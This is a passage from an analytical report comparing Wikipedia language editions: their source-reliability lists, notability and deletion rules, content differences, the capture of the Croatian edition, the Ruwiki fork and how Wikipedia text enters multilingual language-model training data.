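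The ranks probably help because the same number can mean different things in different editions. If a citation survives for a year in a busy English article, hundreds of editors may have seen it and left it alone. In a small edition, it may survive because nobody has looked at the page. A model trained on English would treat both as signs that editors trust the source. D'Ignazi and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to differences in how communities edit.

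Lack of data also contributes. In the smallest editions, each topic had on average only 15 to 35 websites with an English label, so a few errors could change a score considerably. Because the model is scored against the English labels, it also loses points whenever it correctly detects that local editors trust a source that English editors reject.

### Disagreement or lower quality?

Both research groups use the English edition's labels to judge every edition. An earlier version of the modelling study, by D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2024), acknowledges that this disadvantages other languages. When an edition cites many sources that the English edition's editors reject, its own editors may have overlooked a problem, considered the sources and disagreed, or used them for claims they are good enough to support.

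The local lists give some idea of which explanation applies. Many domains that English editors had deprecated or blacklisted were missing from the Chinese, Russian and Swedish lists, so those communities had probably never settled whether to accept them. Others were marked "no consensus" on the Russian or Chinese list, meaning editors had discussed them and disagreed. A count of citations does not distinguish the missing domains from the disputed ones.

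Weak oversight is a more likely explanation than culture for the use of some outlets. European Security's *Pro-Kremlin Disinformation Outlets Referenced by Hundreds of Wikipedia Articles*, a reprint of an EUvsDisinfo report, counted articles that cited any of four such websites. The Russian edition had 136, the Arabic 70, the Spanish 52, the Portuguese 45 and the Vietnamese 32. Most of the citations were to SouthFront. A cultural preference for this source seems unlikely among Spanish or Vietnamese editors, and the English and French editions once had many such articles too. The numbers are tiny for editions with over a million articles each, but many of the articles were about wars in the Middle East, a subject where slant matters.

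Judging an edition by the English list can also make it look better than it is. Only 2.4% of Swedish articles cite any domain on the list, so the comparison leaves out the sources of the other 97.6%. A website's absence from the list isn't evidence of quality, because editors may never have discussed it. The state newspaper in the harbour example would probably be absent, since few English editors would have had to argue about it. An edition could cite that newspaper in every article on national politics and still have a low count of rejected sources.

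Using another rating system would not settle the matter. D'Ignazi and colleagues tried the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website, but only 272 of the 1,156 domains on the English list had one. The two sets of ratings agreed only weakly, and English Wikipedia's editors consider Media Bias/Fact Check generally unreliable. Johnson and colleagues advise against relying on any single rating system, partly because many of them measure political bias, which Wikipedia's editors treat separately from reliability. They also recommend asking whether a slant comes from editors' choices or from the press itself. If every newspaper in a language ignores an event, editors who use only those newspapers will have little to cite about it.

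### Should the editions share one list?

Baigutanova and colleagues suggest that editions could develop a list together. A fabricated story is false in every language, so 300 communities have little reason to investigate the same website separately. Small communities would benefit most, because they could use the results of long discussions that they have too few people to hold themselves. The faster removals in the English edition suggest that a list can work, at least where enough editors act on it.

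The English perennial sources list would be the obvious starting point, but its contents depend on which sources English-speaking editors happen to argue about, and few of these editors can read an Uzbek or Armenian newspaper well enough to judge it. A source can qualify for the list after two discussions with as few as two participants each. On its talk page, English editors have complained that the list is too long and that some entries depend on discussions that are many years old or drew only a few people.

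A binding list could also leave a small edition with almost nothing to cite on local politics if the country's only newspapers belong to the state. Its editors might do better to keep citing those newspapers and attribute the claims to them. Baigutanova and colleagues recognise that agreement would be difficult and say smaller editions must take part, particularly in decisions on sources that only they use.

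The editions already share a global blacklist that blocks links to certain sites unless editors approve an exception. It suits spam and sites such as Infowars, which English Wikipedia editors unanimously deprecated for publishing fake news and conspiracy theories. For lenta.ru or huanqiu.com, a shared page could instead record the evidence, such as fabricated stories or a change of editor, and each community could decide which uses to allow.

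## Who and what gets an article in each edition?

A novelist with two books from an ordinary publisher can have an article in the German Wikipedia even if no newspaper has reviewed the books. The English edition's general notability test is based on how much has been published about the novelist by independent writers, regardless of the number of books. In both editions, editors who disagree about a subject usually discuss it for a week, and then an administrator decides. If the subject fails, the edition has no separate article on it that could enter a training corpus.

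### The English and German tests

Under English Wikipedia's notability guideline, editors presume that a subject merits an article if it has received "significant coverage in reliable sources that are independent of the subject". Coverage is significant if it deals with the subject directly and in detail. A book-length history of IBM counts towards an article on IBM, but a newspaper profile of Bill Clinton that names his school jazz band in passing does not count towards one on the band.

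Editors on the English Wikipedia generally expect more than one such source, and they count several pieces by the same author or organisation as one. Press releases, autobiographies and the subject's own website don't count because they aren't independent. Sources can be in any language, and they count even if the article doesn't cite them yet. Some subjects, such as academics and companies, have separate guidelines.

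The German edition has *Relevanzkriterien* (relevance criteria), which set thresholds for each type of subject. German editors introduced them in April 2004, two years before the English guideline. *›Wikability‹* (Gilbert, 2024) examines how the edition treats writers and quotes the 2022 criteria for authors. An author could qualify with an entry in a recognised reference work or in a comparable source such as Perlentaucher, an online magazine that summarises newspapers' book reviews. Writing a standard work or winning a renowned literary prize was also enough. The criterion editors used most often was two books of fiction, or four of non-fiction, from a regular publisher.

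Self-published books normally don't count, but the criteria make exceptions, including one for books held by at least five research libraries across at least two regional library networks. Editors took this threshold from VG Wort, the society that pays German authors for the copying and lending of their work. According to Gilbert, editors like such rules because they are easy to check, and because anyone who finds the number arbitrary can complain to VG Wort.

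Three imaginary writers show how the two tests differ.

| Writer | German criteria for authors | English general guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Two novels from a regular publisher, no press coverage | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
| One novel, long profiles in three independent newspapers | Has too few books, but editors can argue from the coverage | Presumed to qualify |
| Two self-published novels, each in five research libraries across two networks, no press coverage | Qualifies | Does not qualify |

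This contrast is slightly overstated, because each edition has other ways for a person to qualify for an article. The English edition has provisions on standard works and prizes similar to the German ones. Its guideline *Notability (people)* also lets editors combine several independent sources if none covers the person in depth.

Meeting the German thresholds is enough to qualify for an article, but it isn't required. In 2016, an unregistered user nominated the article on the experimental poet Gregor Weichbrodt for deletion, arguing that he met none of the criteria for authors or artists. Other editors produced evidence of media coverage, and an administrator dismissed the nomination within hours.

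Neither test is stricter for every author. Gilbert considers the German criteria old-fashioned, because they favour printed books over plays, digital work and poems in magazines. The English guideline is biased towards people whom journalists and scholars like to write about.

German editors also rejected a proposal to accept an article in another edition as evidence of notability, so a writer covered by 20 other editions must still meet the German criteria. The editors objected that Wikipedia is not a source and that the looser standards of other editions would weaken their own.

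Japanese editors started much closer to the English approach. In 2006, Japanese Wikipedia's draft notability guideline, *著名性*, was a translation that still had the English sentences above the Japanese ones. It required multiple non-trivial published works from sources independent of the subject. Editors may have changed the rule a great deal in the 20 years since.

### How a deletion discussion works

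An editor who doubts that a subject is notable can nominate its article for deletion but must give a reason. The German edition accepts nominations from people without an account, and Gilbert suggests this may be one reason for its strict reputation. Other editors then argue for keeping the article, deleting it, or merging it into a longer one. An administrator reads the arguments and decides. After a deletion, editors can write a new article if better sources appear.

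*Variation in Strategies for Deleting Unusable Content Across the Major Wikimedia Projects* (Skolik and Konieczny, 2024) compares this procedure in ten large editions (Dutch, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Polish, Russian, Spanish and Swedish), using the rules and 20 discussions from each. The procedures are similar, probably because most communities copied them from the English edition. Nearly all the editions allow seven days for discussion, though some Russian and Japanese discussions stay open for months. All ten ask participants for arguments rather than votes, and Polish editors even cross out comments that give no reason.

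The editions differ in what they require before an editor nominates an article for deletion and in how they lay out the discussion page. The English edition requires editors to look for sources first, while the Polish edition only advises them to tell the article's author. The Swedish page has separate sections for people who want to keep, delete or merge the article. The Italian page marks long discussions with warmer colours, and the Polish page reminds editors to be civil. The French edition puts several long explanations of the procedure above each discussion.

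These details could affect decisions. For example, a page that sorts comments by their conclusion makes it easy to count how many people took each side, and a long introduction may help newcomers or discourage them. Skolik and Konieczny did not test these effects.

The researchers sorted 760 comments by subject. Just over half were about Wikipedia's main principles, and nearly a third of the total were about notability. The arguments were similar across editions, except that Japanese editors often used the discussions to deal with copyright violations, which most other editions handle elsewhere. Of the 18 comments on copyright, 15 came from the Japanese edition. The researchers read only Polish, English and Russian and relied on machine translation for the rest. Twenty discussions are enough to show what kinds of argument editors use, but too few to show how often an edition deletes articles.

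Administrators are supposed to weigh the arguments, but they rarely overrule the majority. Martini (2023), in *Notable enough?*, analysed discussions of biographies on the German edition in 2020 and found that administrators went against most participants in only 13% of cases. They may have been counting votes, or the side with the better arguments may usually have won more support. The sample included 362 decisions by 35 administrators, four of whom made more than half.

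### Is the German edition stricter?

In 2009, German bloggers protested against the deletion of an article on MOGIS, an association of people who had suffered sexual abuse as children. Bayer reported in *German Wikipedia under fire from inclusionists* that the dispute reached the national press and led to a public debate in Berlin. Arne Klempert, a Wikimedia Foundation board member who defended the notability criteria, conceded that the German edition was slightly more restrictive than the English one.

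Tim Bartel, a board member of the German Wikimedia association, compared deletion requests in the German and English editions in August and September 2009. About 60% succeeded in each. Bayer left this figure out of the article, explaining in a comment below it that the count omitted speedy deletions and that the English edition probably had fewer hopeless pages to discuss, because it didn't let people without an account create articles. A reader added that the rate doesn't account for how many articles editors nominate. If German editors nominated twice as large a share of their articles, their edition would be much stricter even though 60% of requests succeeded in both.

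A fairer comparison would apply both editions' tests to the same people, companies and events. Bartel's count and the studies by Skolik and Konieczny and by Martini did not do this. Such a comparison would also have to separate subjects that editors rejected from those that nobody had written about. Donna Strickland, a Canadian physicist, had no article in either edition when she won a Nobel Prize in 2018. English editors had turned down an earlier attempt to create one, while the German edition had never had an article about her.

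### Whose biographies do editors question?

In 2020, editors of the German edition nominated 2,592 biographies for deletion. Martini compared the outcomes for women and men, then compared the results with a 2023 study by the sociologist Francesca Tripodi, which covered three years of the English edition.

| | German edition | English edition |
|---|---|---|
| Women's share of existing biographies | 16.3% | 17–18% |
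| Women's share of biographies nominated for deletion | 26.3% | About 25% |
| Share of nominated women's biographies that editors kept | 43.0% | About 25% |
| Share of nominated men's biographies that editors kept | 35.2% | 17% |

Editors of both the German and English editions question women's biographies disproportionately often, but are more likely to keep them after a deletion nomination. The difference between the two editions' keep rates is weak evidence of which is stricter, because each rate depends on which articles editors nominate.

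The gap in nominations may be smaller than it looks. Women made up 21.5% of the biographies that German editors created and kept in 2020, a larger share than among older biographies. If editors mostly nominate new articles, the 2020 share is the better baseline, and using it cuts the German gap from 10 percentage points to about five. The English gap might also shrink, since Tripodi compared nominations with all existing biographies.

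Deletion hardly changed the balance between women and men in the German edition. Women were the subjects of 23.9% of the deleted biographies, close to their share of new ones. Editors deleted only 1,626 biographies that year and created more than 50,000 that were kept. These figures don't include articles that people never wrote because they expected editors to delete them. One professor commented under Bayer's report that repeated deletions, including of articles about women, were a reason to stop writing for the German edition.

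Women's biographies also took more work to defend. The median discussion was 455 words long for a woman and 293 for a man. Even when an administrator decided to keep a woman's biography, 23% of participants had wanted to delete it, compared with 13% for men.

Martini tested several explanations. Specific criteria were available in 84% of discussions, with no significant difference between women and men, so the pattern doesn't seem to come from women working more often in fields for which the German edition has no such criteria and editors have to rely on their own judgment. Editors complained about missing or poor sources more often when the subject was a woman. Yet among the biographies they kept, 77% of women's had at least one reference when nominated, compared with 63% of men's, though this count doesn't measure the quality of the references. The most active nominators showed no clear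 bias against women, so a few hostile users did not cause the pattern.

Martini concludes that many editors are each slightly more likely to doubt a woman's notability. The numbers fit this explanation, but the higher keep rate doesn't prove that the nominations were unfair. Some participants openly argued for keeping women's biographies because Wikipedia has so few, and their support may have saved borderline articles.

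Evidence on race is much weaker. Lemieux, Zhang and Tripodi (2023) studied 843 academics whose biographies English editors had nominated for deletion between 2017 and 2020. They scored each academic's online presence based on mentions in the news. White men whose biographies were kept had significantly higher scores than those whose biographies were deleted. For white women and for people of colour, the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that editors apply the notability rules unequally.

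*Gender, race and notability in deletion discussions*, by XOR'easter and Bayer, criticizes this study in detail. XOR'easter, a Wikipedia editor, objects that editors don't judge academics by their online presence. English Wikipedia's guideline for academics has eight criteria, such as how often other researchers cite their work, and an academic needs to meet only one. The study described a Wikipedia page on search engines as a test of notability, but that page tells editors never to rely on the number of search results.

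The study included 419 white men but only 69 women of colour, and a real difference can easily fail to reach significance in such a small group. The gap between the median scores of kept and deleted biographies was larger for women of colour than for white men. XOR'easter also found that the study left out editors' reasons for deletion when it quoted their comments.

XOR'easter has an obvious interest in defending the community, but anyone can check these objections against the guidelines and the study's own figures. The objections show that this score can't be used to tell whether editors treat all groups equally, because it measures something editors weren't supposed to consider.

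### When an edition rejects the sources

The English test depends on reliable sources, so a decision about a publication's reliability can decide whether a subject gets an article. English Wikipedia's *notability quiz* gives the example of Acme, an imaginary company with three sources. The New York Times is reliable but mentions Acme in only one sentence. A profile on a Forbes blog is long enough, but companies often sponsor such posts or supply the material for them. A technology blog reviewed Acme in detail, but its author published the review without an editor. None of the three counts, so Acme fails the test. Editors of another edition could apply the same rule but accept the two blogs and approve the article.

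The German thresholds make press coverage less important for some subjects, but give publishers, libraries and prize juries more influence. They also rely partly on German institutions such as Perlentaucher, and five German research libraries are unlikely to hold work by a self-published author from Kenya.

English editors accept sources in any language, but somebody has to find and read them. In 2013, a user nominated the article on Ștefan Hrușcă, a Romanian singer famous for Christmas carols, for deletion and described him as a little-known Hungarian. Editors who knew Romania objected at once, and one of them supplied coverage from leading Romanian media. Other subjects have no editors with that knowledge to defend them. According to the English edition's own page on systemic bias, which Gilbert quotes, English speakers have little incentive to look for sources in the subject's language.

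Suppose one of the dockworkers in the harbour example leads the protest, and only the state newspaper has written about her at length. Editors of the national-language edition trust the newspaper, so they can give her an article, but English editors who consider it unreliable cannot, at least under the general guideline. Her only Wikipedia biography would then be in the edition that relies on the newspaper's account, though English editors could still mention her in an article about the protest.

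## Do different rules produce different content?

Two editions' articles on the same person often contain different facts. In a comparison of 2,700 biographies, the typical English article shared only 35% of its facts with the French one and 23% with the Russian one. Different rules could explain this, but so could different sources and interests. The best evidence that control over an encyclopedia changes its articles comes from two extreme cases: the Croatian edition, which a small group of administrators dominated for about a decade, and Ruwiki, a Russian copy of Wikipedia whose editors changed the text of about 18,000 articles. There is much less evidence on the effects of ordinary rules.

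### How large are the differences?

*Locating Information Gaps and Narrative Inconsistencies Across Languages* (Samir, Park and colleagues, 2024) compared the biographies with a method called InfoGap. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, first splits each paragraph into single facts, such as a basketball player's date of birth. A second program converts each fact into a list of numbers that represents its meaning regardless of language, and uses them to find the two most similar facts in the other language's article. GPT-4 then judges whether the original fact follows from either of them, ignoring minor details.

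The researchers checked 80 facts by hand for each pair of languages. InfoGap's F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, were between 0.78 and 0.90. Running GPT-4 on every biography would have cost too much, so they trained smaller models to imitate its judgments, and these models were similarly accurate.

The overlap depends on which article one starts from, and on whether the person is a local.

| Median share of facts | All biographies | French or Russian people only |
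|---|---|---|
| English facts also in the French article | 35% | 52% |
| French facts also in the English article | 55% | 29% |
| English facts also in the Russian article | 23% | 29% |
| Russian facts also in the English article | 66% | 44% |

English articles usually contain more, so a smaller share of their facts appears in the other edition's article than the other way round. This pattern reverses for the 148 French people in the sample. For the 66 Russians, the gap between the two shares narrows from 43 percentage points to 15. This could happen even if the editions had the same rules, since French editors presumably care more about French people and have more French sources.

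An English article can also be far less detailed than its counterpart in another language. *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 300 English biographies of women from non-English-speaking countries, each paired with a French, Chinese or Azerbaijani article. On average, the English articles contained 31 claims and their counterparts 89. The researchers deliberately favoured pairs in which the English article was less detailed, so the typical gap is probably much smaller.

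Information missing from one edition isn't always a loss, because it may be wrong. *WikiGap* (2025) describes a tool that uses InfoGap to show readers of English articles what other editions contain. In one of its examples, the French article on Peking duck includes the claim that the dish became a favourite of Empress Cixi in the 18th century, and the English article doesn't. That date can't be right, because Cixi was born in 1835.

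*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) compared how 20 editions write about the same concepts, across all 190 pairs, and found them more alike on science than on religion. Each edition's neutrality policy applies to both subjects, so cultural differences could easily explain this.

### Are some people treated more harshly?

Half of the 2,700 biographies in the InfoGap study are of LGBT people. The other half are of people who are similar in most other respects, so researchers can test whether an edition treats the two groups differently. An earlier study, *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* (2020), found that Russian articles on LGBT people were more negative than those on comparable people. English articles didn't show this difference, and the Spanish results were mixed.

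Samir and colleagues conclude that the Russian edition gives disproportionate space to negative facts about LGBT people, but their figures support this only indirectly. They estimate that 51% of the negative facts in Russian biographies of LGBT people also appear in the English biographies, compared with 39% for other people. When they instead checked whether facts in the English articles also appeared in the Russian ones, they found no clear sign that Russian editors were especially likely to include negative facts when the person was LGBT. Negative facts also made up only 1.4% of all facts in Russian biographies, compared with 7.7% in English and 10.2% in French.

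Individual examples are also hard to interpret. The Russian article on Apple's Tim Cook mentioned that he had asked employees to donate to Ukraine, while the English article did not. Samir and colleagues suggest that English editors may have wanted to appear neutral about a war that divides Americans. Russian editors may also have found the appeal more relevant to their readers, or perhaps no English editor had yet taken the time to add it.

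### What else could cause the differences?

Governance-driven divergence is a difference in content caused by the editions' rules or how they enforce them. To identify it, a researcher has to rule out other explanations. Johnson and Lescak group the causes of differences between editions under local context, community and governance, and technology.

Local context includes the places and cultures that editors know and the sources they can get. Even when two editions cover the same subject, editors often choose images from their own culture. If a language has few digital sources, its editors may have to rely on foreign publications and describe local events from an outsider's view.

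Community and governance include written rules as well as habits and the size, age and membership of the community. The rules on copyrighted images have an obvious effect. The English edition allows these images in some circumstances under the American principle of fair use, but Wikimedia Commons, the image library that all editions share, does not. English articles therefore contain many company logos and film posters that are missing elsewhere.

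Software affects which edits survive and what researchers can collect. The English edition has filters that stop many bad edits before publication and bots that remove others soon afterwards. In some editions, the software fills in details such as a town's population or a country's flag from another page or a database. Readers see these details, but a dataset built from the article's source code may not contain them.

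These causes overlap because a community with few volunteers may have looser rules, older text and fewer bots all at once. Researchers cannot separate them by comparing finished articles. Editors who follow the same policy can also produce different articles. *Wikipedia in Wartime* (Kurek, Budak and Gilbert, 2024) cites research on Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim. The Hindi, Urdu and English editions covered and organised the topic differently, although editors of all three tried to be neutral.

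Some contradictions arise because one edition is out of date. In July 2025, a German newspaper, the Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung, checked more than 1,000 random German articles and found outdated information in at least 20% of them. German editors had missed that the southern peak of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain, had lost so much ice that the northern peak was now higher. The English edition had the correct information, as The Signpost (2025) reported. The German edition has about half as many volunteers as in 2008 and about four times as many articles, which is enough to explain the outdated information.

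### The takeover of the Croatian edition

From at least 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian Wikipedia and introduced far-right bias and false information. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) examines how this happened, using interviews with 15 people, including editors of the Croatian and Serbian editions. Governance capture means a small group takes over an edition's administration and uses it to impose its own views.

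The edition's founders became less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators replaced them. For a time, one of the new leaders was practically the only active bureaucrat, an editor who can appoint administrators. A second leader organised the group in private chats on Discord and Telegram and installed friendly administrators. He also installed two checkusers, editors who can see technical data that helps reveal whether one person is using several accounts. According to one interviewee, one of these checkusers later fabricated such data. The group used fake accounts to rig administrator elections.

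The article on Jasenovac shows how this control changed the text. Jasenovac was a Second World War concentration camp run by the Ustaše, a Croatian fascist movement that murdered hundreds of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and political opponents. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp, but between 2017 and 2020 the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp". It also gave Holocaust deniers' much lower estimates of the number of victims the same weight as historians' estimates, which clearly breached the neutrality policy.

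Anyone could still try to correct the article, but administrators reverted, blocked or banned editors who disagreed with them. They blocked one editor for pointing out the far-right bias, citing a rule against hate speech. Another interviewee said that administrators watched for edits on LGBT subjects and deleted them over details of language or style. The edition had no written policy on blocking, so it was hard to show that a block was improper.

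Editors complained for years in discussions open to all Wikimedia projects. The press covered the story, and in 2018 the news site Balkan Insight described how the edition had made a concentration camp "disappear". By 2020, volunteers had got many of the administrators removed. In November of that year, a community discussion ended with the group's leader banned from all Wikimedia projects (Smallbones, 2021, *Croatian Wikipedia*). In June 2021, the Wikimedia Foundation published a report on the case by an outside expert, who remained anonymous, presumably to avoid harassment.

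New administrators then began writing rules for their own conduct, though the blocking policy was still a proposal in October 2022. One editor said the community had welcomed an article on Croatia's minority languages that would have been "impossible" to write before.

### Why did the Serbian edition resist?

The Serbian edition started in the same month as the Croatian one, uses the same software and serves speakers of a closely related standard language. Both were attractive targets for a takeover, because about four million devices visited each of them per month and national history matters to many of their readers. The Bosnian edition has a much smaller audience. Interviewees described the Serbo-Croatian edition as a refuge for people tired of nationalist disputes, with little influence on the public. Kharazian and colleagues think their limited reach explains why nobody took over these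 two editions, but it doesn't explain why nobody took over the Serbian one.

Early on, one of the Serbian edition's founders made anyone who edited for a month an administrator, and anyone who stayed for two months a bureaucrat. This produced a large and politically mixed leadership. One editor estimated that it was about half liberal and half right-wing, so neither side could easily take over.

The Serbian community also wrote down limits on administrators' power, including a procedure for removing them and a detailed policy on when they could block people. Editors could vote in administrator elections only if their accounts were at least three months old and had a certain number of recent edits, which made fake accounts less useful. Serbia also had an active Wikimedia association. Such associations don't normally decide what articles contain, but they bring in new volunteers and outside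 attention.

Comparing these editions rules out some explanations for the takeover, such as software or the age of the project, but it doesn't rule out community size. The Serbian edition averaged 318 active editors a month from 2016, compared with 181 on the Croatian one, and Serbian has about 7.3 million native speakers to Croatian's 4.9 million. A larger community is harder to capture, whatever its rules. The takeover may also have caused part of the gap in editor numbers, since several interviewees said that editors had left because of the hostile atmosphere.

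The same problem affects the written rules. The version of the Croatian administrators' page that Kharazian and colleagues examined dates from June 2021, after the takeover. It had no procedure for removing an administrator, but the group in charge for the previous decade had little reason to want one. The lack of such rules may have helped the group take control, but it may also have been a result of that control.

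The interviews also have gaps. None of the researchers spoke the languages fluently, and they conducted their video interviews in English. They contacted two former administrators who had reportedly played key roles, but neither replied. Most interviewees saw the takeover as a threat, and some had spent years fighting such problems.

The Serbian article on Jasenovac would also be a poor standard for measuring the effect on the Croatian one. Many of the camp's victims were Serbs, so Serbian editors had reasons to write about it differently. The Serbian edition resisted capture, but that didn't make it neutral. An early version of its article on the 1995 Srebrenica massacre, in which the Bosnian Serb army killed Bosniaks, played down the killings.

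The Croatian case is therefore strong evidence that a group of administrators changed what articles said, because witnesses and public discussions describe how they did it. It is weaker evidence about which rules would have stopped them. The edition formally shared Wikipedia's core content policies throughout, so the failure was in enforcing them.

It may not be unique. Kharazian and colleagues list similar complaints about the Azerbaijani, Japanese, Chechen and Hindi editions, in varying detail. The complaint about the Azerbaijani edition linked abuse by administrators to false history in articles on the Armenian genocide. In 2021, the Foundation banned several administrators of the Chinese edition over what it called "infiltration concerns".

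### Ruwiki: the same text under new control

Ruwiki went online in June 2023 as a fork of the Russian Wikipedia, meaning a copy that develops separately. Its editors then altered articles to comply with Russian law. Its founder, Vladimir Medeyko, had been the director of Wikimedia Russia, a local association of Wikipedia supporters. Ruwiki isn't a Wikipedia edition, but it is a useful comparison because, unlike any two editions, it and the Russian Wikipedia began with the same articles in the same language.

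*Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan et al., 2025) examined 1,925,452 pages between May and September 2023. It compared Ruwiki's latest version of each page with the Wikipedia version it was based on, so later edits on Wikipedia did not count as Ruwiki's changes. About 97% of the pages were unaltered copies, and 0.9% were unavailable on Ruwiki. Ruwiki's editors had changed 33,664 pages, or 1.75%. They had changed the text in a little over half of these, and only elements such as formatting, references or images in the rest.

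The changed pages received 14.2% of the Russian Wikipedia's page views, about eight times the average per page. They were also more disputed, with a revert rate on Wikipedia nearly twice that of the pages Ruwiki copied unchanged. Ruwiki's editors changed 77.5% of the pages about both Russia and Ukraine.

To sort the changes by subject, the researchers had a language model summarise the edits to 30,599 articles. They then grouped similar summaries and used the model to correct the groups.

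| Kind of change | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Presenting occupied Ukrainian territory as Russian | 24.2% |
| General updates to templates, references and geographical labels | 18.2% |
| Labels on cultural subjects, including age ratings | 11.8% |
| Wording about the war, such as removing "invasion" | 11.2% |
| Removing notices that advise editors to be careful | 10.4% |
| Descriptions of sanctions | 8.2% |
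| Labels on Russian legislation and medicines | 5.3% |
| LGBT rights and history | 0.5% |
| Other | 10.2% |

The categories on territory, wording and sanctions all concern the war in Ukraine and together make up about 44% of the edits. Ruwiki's editors replaced "Donetsk Oblast", the Ukrainian name of a region, with "Donetsk People's Republic", the name used by the Russian-backed authorities. They removed mentions of Ukraine's parliament from 2,358 articles. They often deleted references to Ukrainian government websites and added references to the Russian government and the occupation administrations.

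The percentages are approximate. The model labelled 92% of the edits as fitting their final categories, but it had also helped create the categories and sort the edits. The study leaves out articles that Ruwiki's editors wrote from scratch and covers only the project's first months.

Ruwiki started with the Russian Wikipedia's text and uses the same language, so neither can explain these changes. But Ruwiki got new editors, new management and a duty to follow Russian law all at once, so the comparison measures their combined effect. Ruwiki's editors may also have been paid, since 53% of its edits fell within weekday working hours, compared with 40% on the Russian Wikipedia. Trokhymovych and colleagues note that this difference could also arise if the Russian Wikipedia's editors live in more time zones.

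Ruwiki also shows how averages can hide differences. A random sample of 1,000 pages would include only about ten with altered text, so a researcher could easily conclude that the two encyclopedias were the same. Medeyko has announced plans to use Ruwiki to train language models.

### How a change of rule could reveal its effect

A researcher can isolate the effect of a single rule by comparing articles before and after an edition adopts it, then making the same comparison in an edition that doesn't. Suppose the edition in the harbour example stops accepting the state newspaper as a source. The researcher picks 200 political subjects that both this edition and a neighbouring one cover, and counts the articles that state a government accusation as fact in both editions, before and after the change.

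| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edition that changed its rule | 80 of 200 (40%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | −15 points |
| Edition that kept its rule | 60 of 200 (30%) | 48 of 200 (24%) | −6 points |

The share fell by 15 points in the edition that changed its rule, but it also fell by six points in the edition that kept its rule, perhaps because new foreign reporting gave editors of both editions better sources. The difference-in-differences method subtracts the second drop from the first, which leaves an estimated effect of nine points. A researcher who looked only at the first edition would attribute all 15 points to the rule.

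The estimate is right only if both editions would have changed by the same amount without the new rule. Nobody can observe that directly, but the researcher can compare how the editions changed in earlier years. If the share had already been falling nine points a year faster in the first edition, the rule may have done nothing.

Communities don't adopt rules at random, either. If editors who distrust the state newspaper join the edition, they may vote for the new rule and also rewrite the articles. They might have rewritten them even if they had lost the vote. If editors of the neighbouring edition translate the corrected articles, both editions improve and the estimate of the rule's effect comes out too small. Comparing several editions would help, as would checking articles on subjects the rule doesn't affect, such as football results.

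*Cross-Platform and Cross-Lingual Dynamics of Wikipedia Sharing and Contribution* (Matsui, 2026) used this design to study whether articles grow after people share them on social media. When a scientist wins a Nobel Prize, for example, people share the article and editors update it, so the sharing may not have caused the updates. Matsui therefore compared each shared article with versions in other languages that nobody had shared on the same platform, since the prize would prompt updates there too. The average link between sharing and growth was negligible. Articles did grow measurably more when many people shared them on the same day, but Matsui does not claim that the sharing caused the growth. Researchers could study rules the same way if they can find a clear date on which one edition changed its rules and others did not.

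### A real rule change: accounts on the Portuguese edition

On 4 October 2020, after a community vote, the Portuguese edition began requiring an account to edit articles. The Wikimedia Foundation's report on the change, *IP Editing*, compares monthly averages with those of the same months a year earlier.

| | Oct–Dec 2020 | Jan–Mar 2021 | Apr–Jun 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits reverted within 48 hours | −47% | −44% | −47% |
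| Blocks of accounts or addresses | −86% | −79% | −76% |
| Lasting human edits, all pages | −1% | +2% | +6% |
| Lasting human edits, content pages | −3% | −7% | +1% |

A lasting edit here is one that nobody reverted within 48 hours. Reverts and blocks fell so sharply and for so long that the rule almost certainly reduced vandalism. Of the 19 Portuguese editors who answered a survey, 14 supported the rule, and several said they now had more time for articles and newcomers.

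It is much less clear whether the edition also lost good contributions. In the first three months, lasting edits rose by 13.5% across all Wikipedias but fell by about 1% on the Portuguese edition. A simple difference-in-differences calculation would put the loss at about 14 percentage points. The Foundation instead forecast how many edits the Portuguese edition would have received without the rule, and found no statistical evidence of a loss.

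The choice of comparison matters a great deal here. In *Estimate the number of edits on Portuguese Wikipedia* (2021), a task on Wikimedia Phabricator, the Foundation's task tracker, a commenter asked why anyone should expect the Portuguese edition to follow the others, and whether edits to these editions had risen and fallen together in the past. The commenter also pointed out that world events were affecting communities differently at the time.

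According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Estimate the impact of the growth features on ptwiki*, the Foundation had also partly switched on new features for the Portuguese edition four days before the rule took effect. The Foundation estimated that these features raised edits to content pages by only about 0.5%, so they probably make little difference to the result.

The Wikimedia Foundation recommended repeating the experiment on two more editions, and warned against predicting results elsewhere from a single case. Other researchers had already studied 136 cases in which online communities began to require accounts. The Signpost reported in August 2021 that these researchers had expected the requirement to reduce good contributions as well as bad ones, and had found abrupt shifts that supported this. It noted that the Portuguese evaluation did not quite match their findings.

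All these figures count edits, so they don't measure whether Portuguese articles became more neutral, cited different sources or left out different facts. The fall in citations of rejected sources on the English edition is closer to a test of content, but editors can change a reference without changing the sentence it supports. Researchers could instead use a method such as InfoGap to compare article text from before and after a rule change, both in the edition that changed its rule and in several that didn't.

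## How does Wikipedia text enter multilingual training data?

Wikipedia makes up less than half a percent of the text that developers can easily collect to train a language model in Russian and German but, by a rough estimate, about 8% in Armenian. A Wikipedia edition's rules can therefore affect a much larger part of the training text in some languages than in others. They may also affect which text is included from other websites, because some developers choose web pages by how closely the pages resemble Wikipedia.

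### From article to training text

The Wikimedia Foundation regularly publishes a full copy of each edition, called a dump. Its articles are in wikitext, the code that editors type, which mixes sentences with links, tables and templates. Developers use programs to extract the sentences, and Johnson and Lescak found that these programs differ considerably. A short script from the makers of fastText, a text-processing tool, removes only basic formatting. The program behind BERT's training data also fills in templates, and another process removes tables, lists and reference sections because they rarely contain good prose.

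Removing the references affects how much of Wikipedia's sourcing rules carries over into the training data. Suppose the article on the harbour protest calls the dockworkers extremists and cites the state newspaper in a footnote. After cleaning, the model trains on the accusation without its source. If the editors had written "according to the state newspaper" in the sentence, the attribution would remain.

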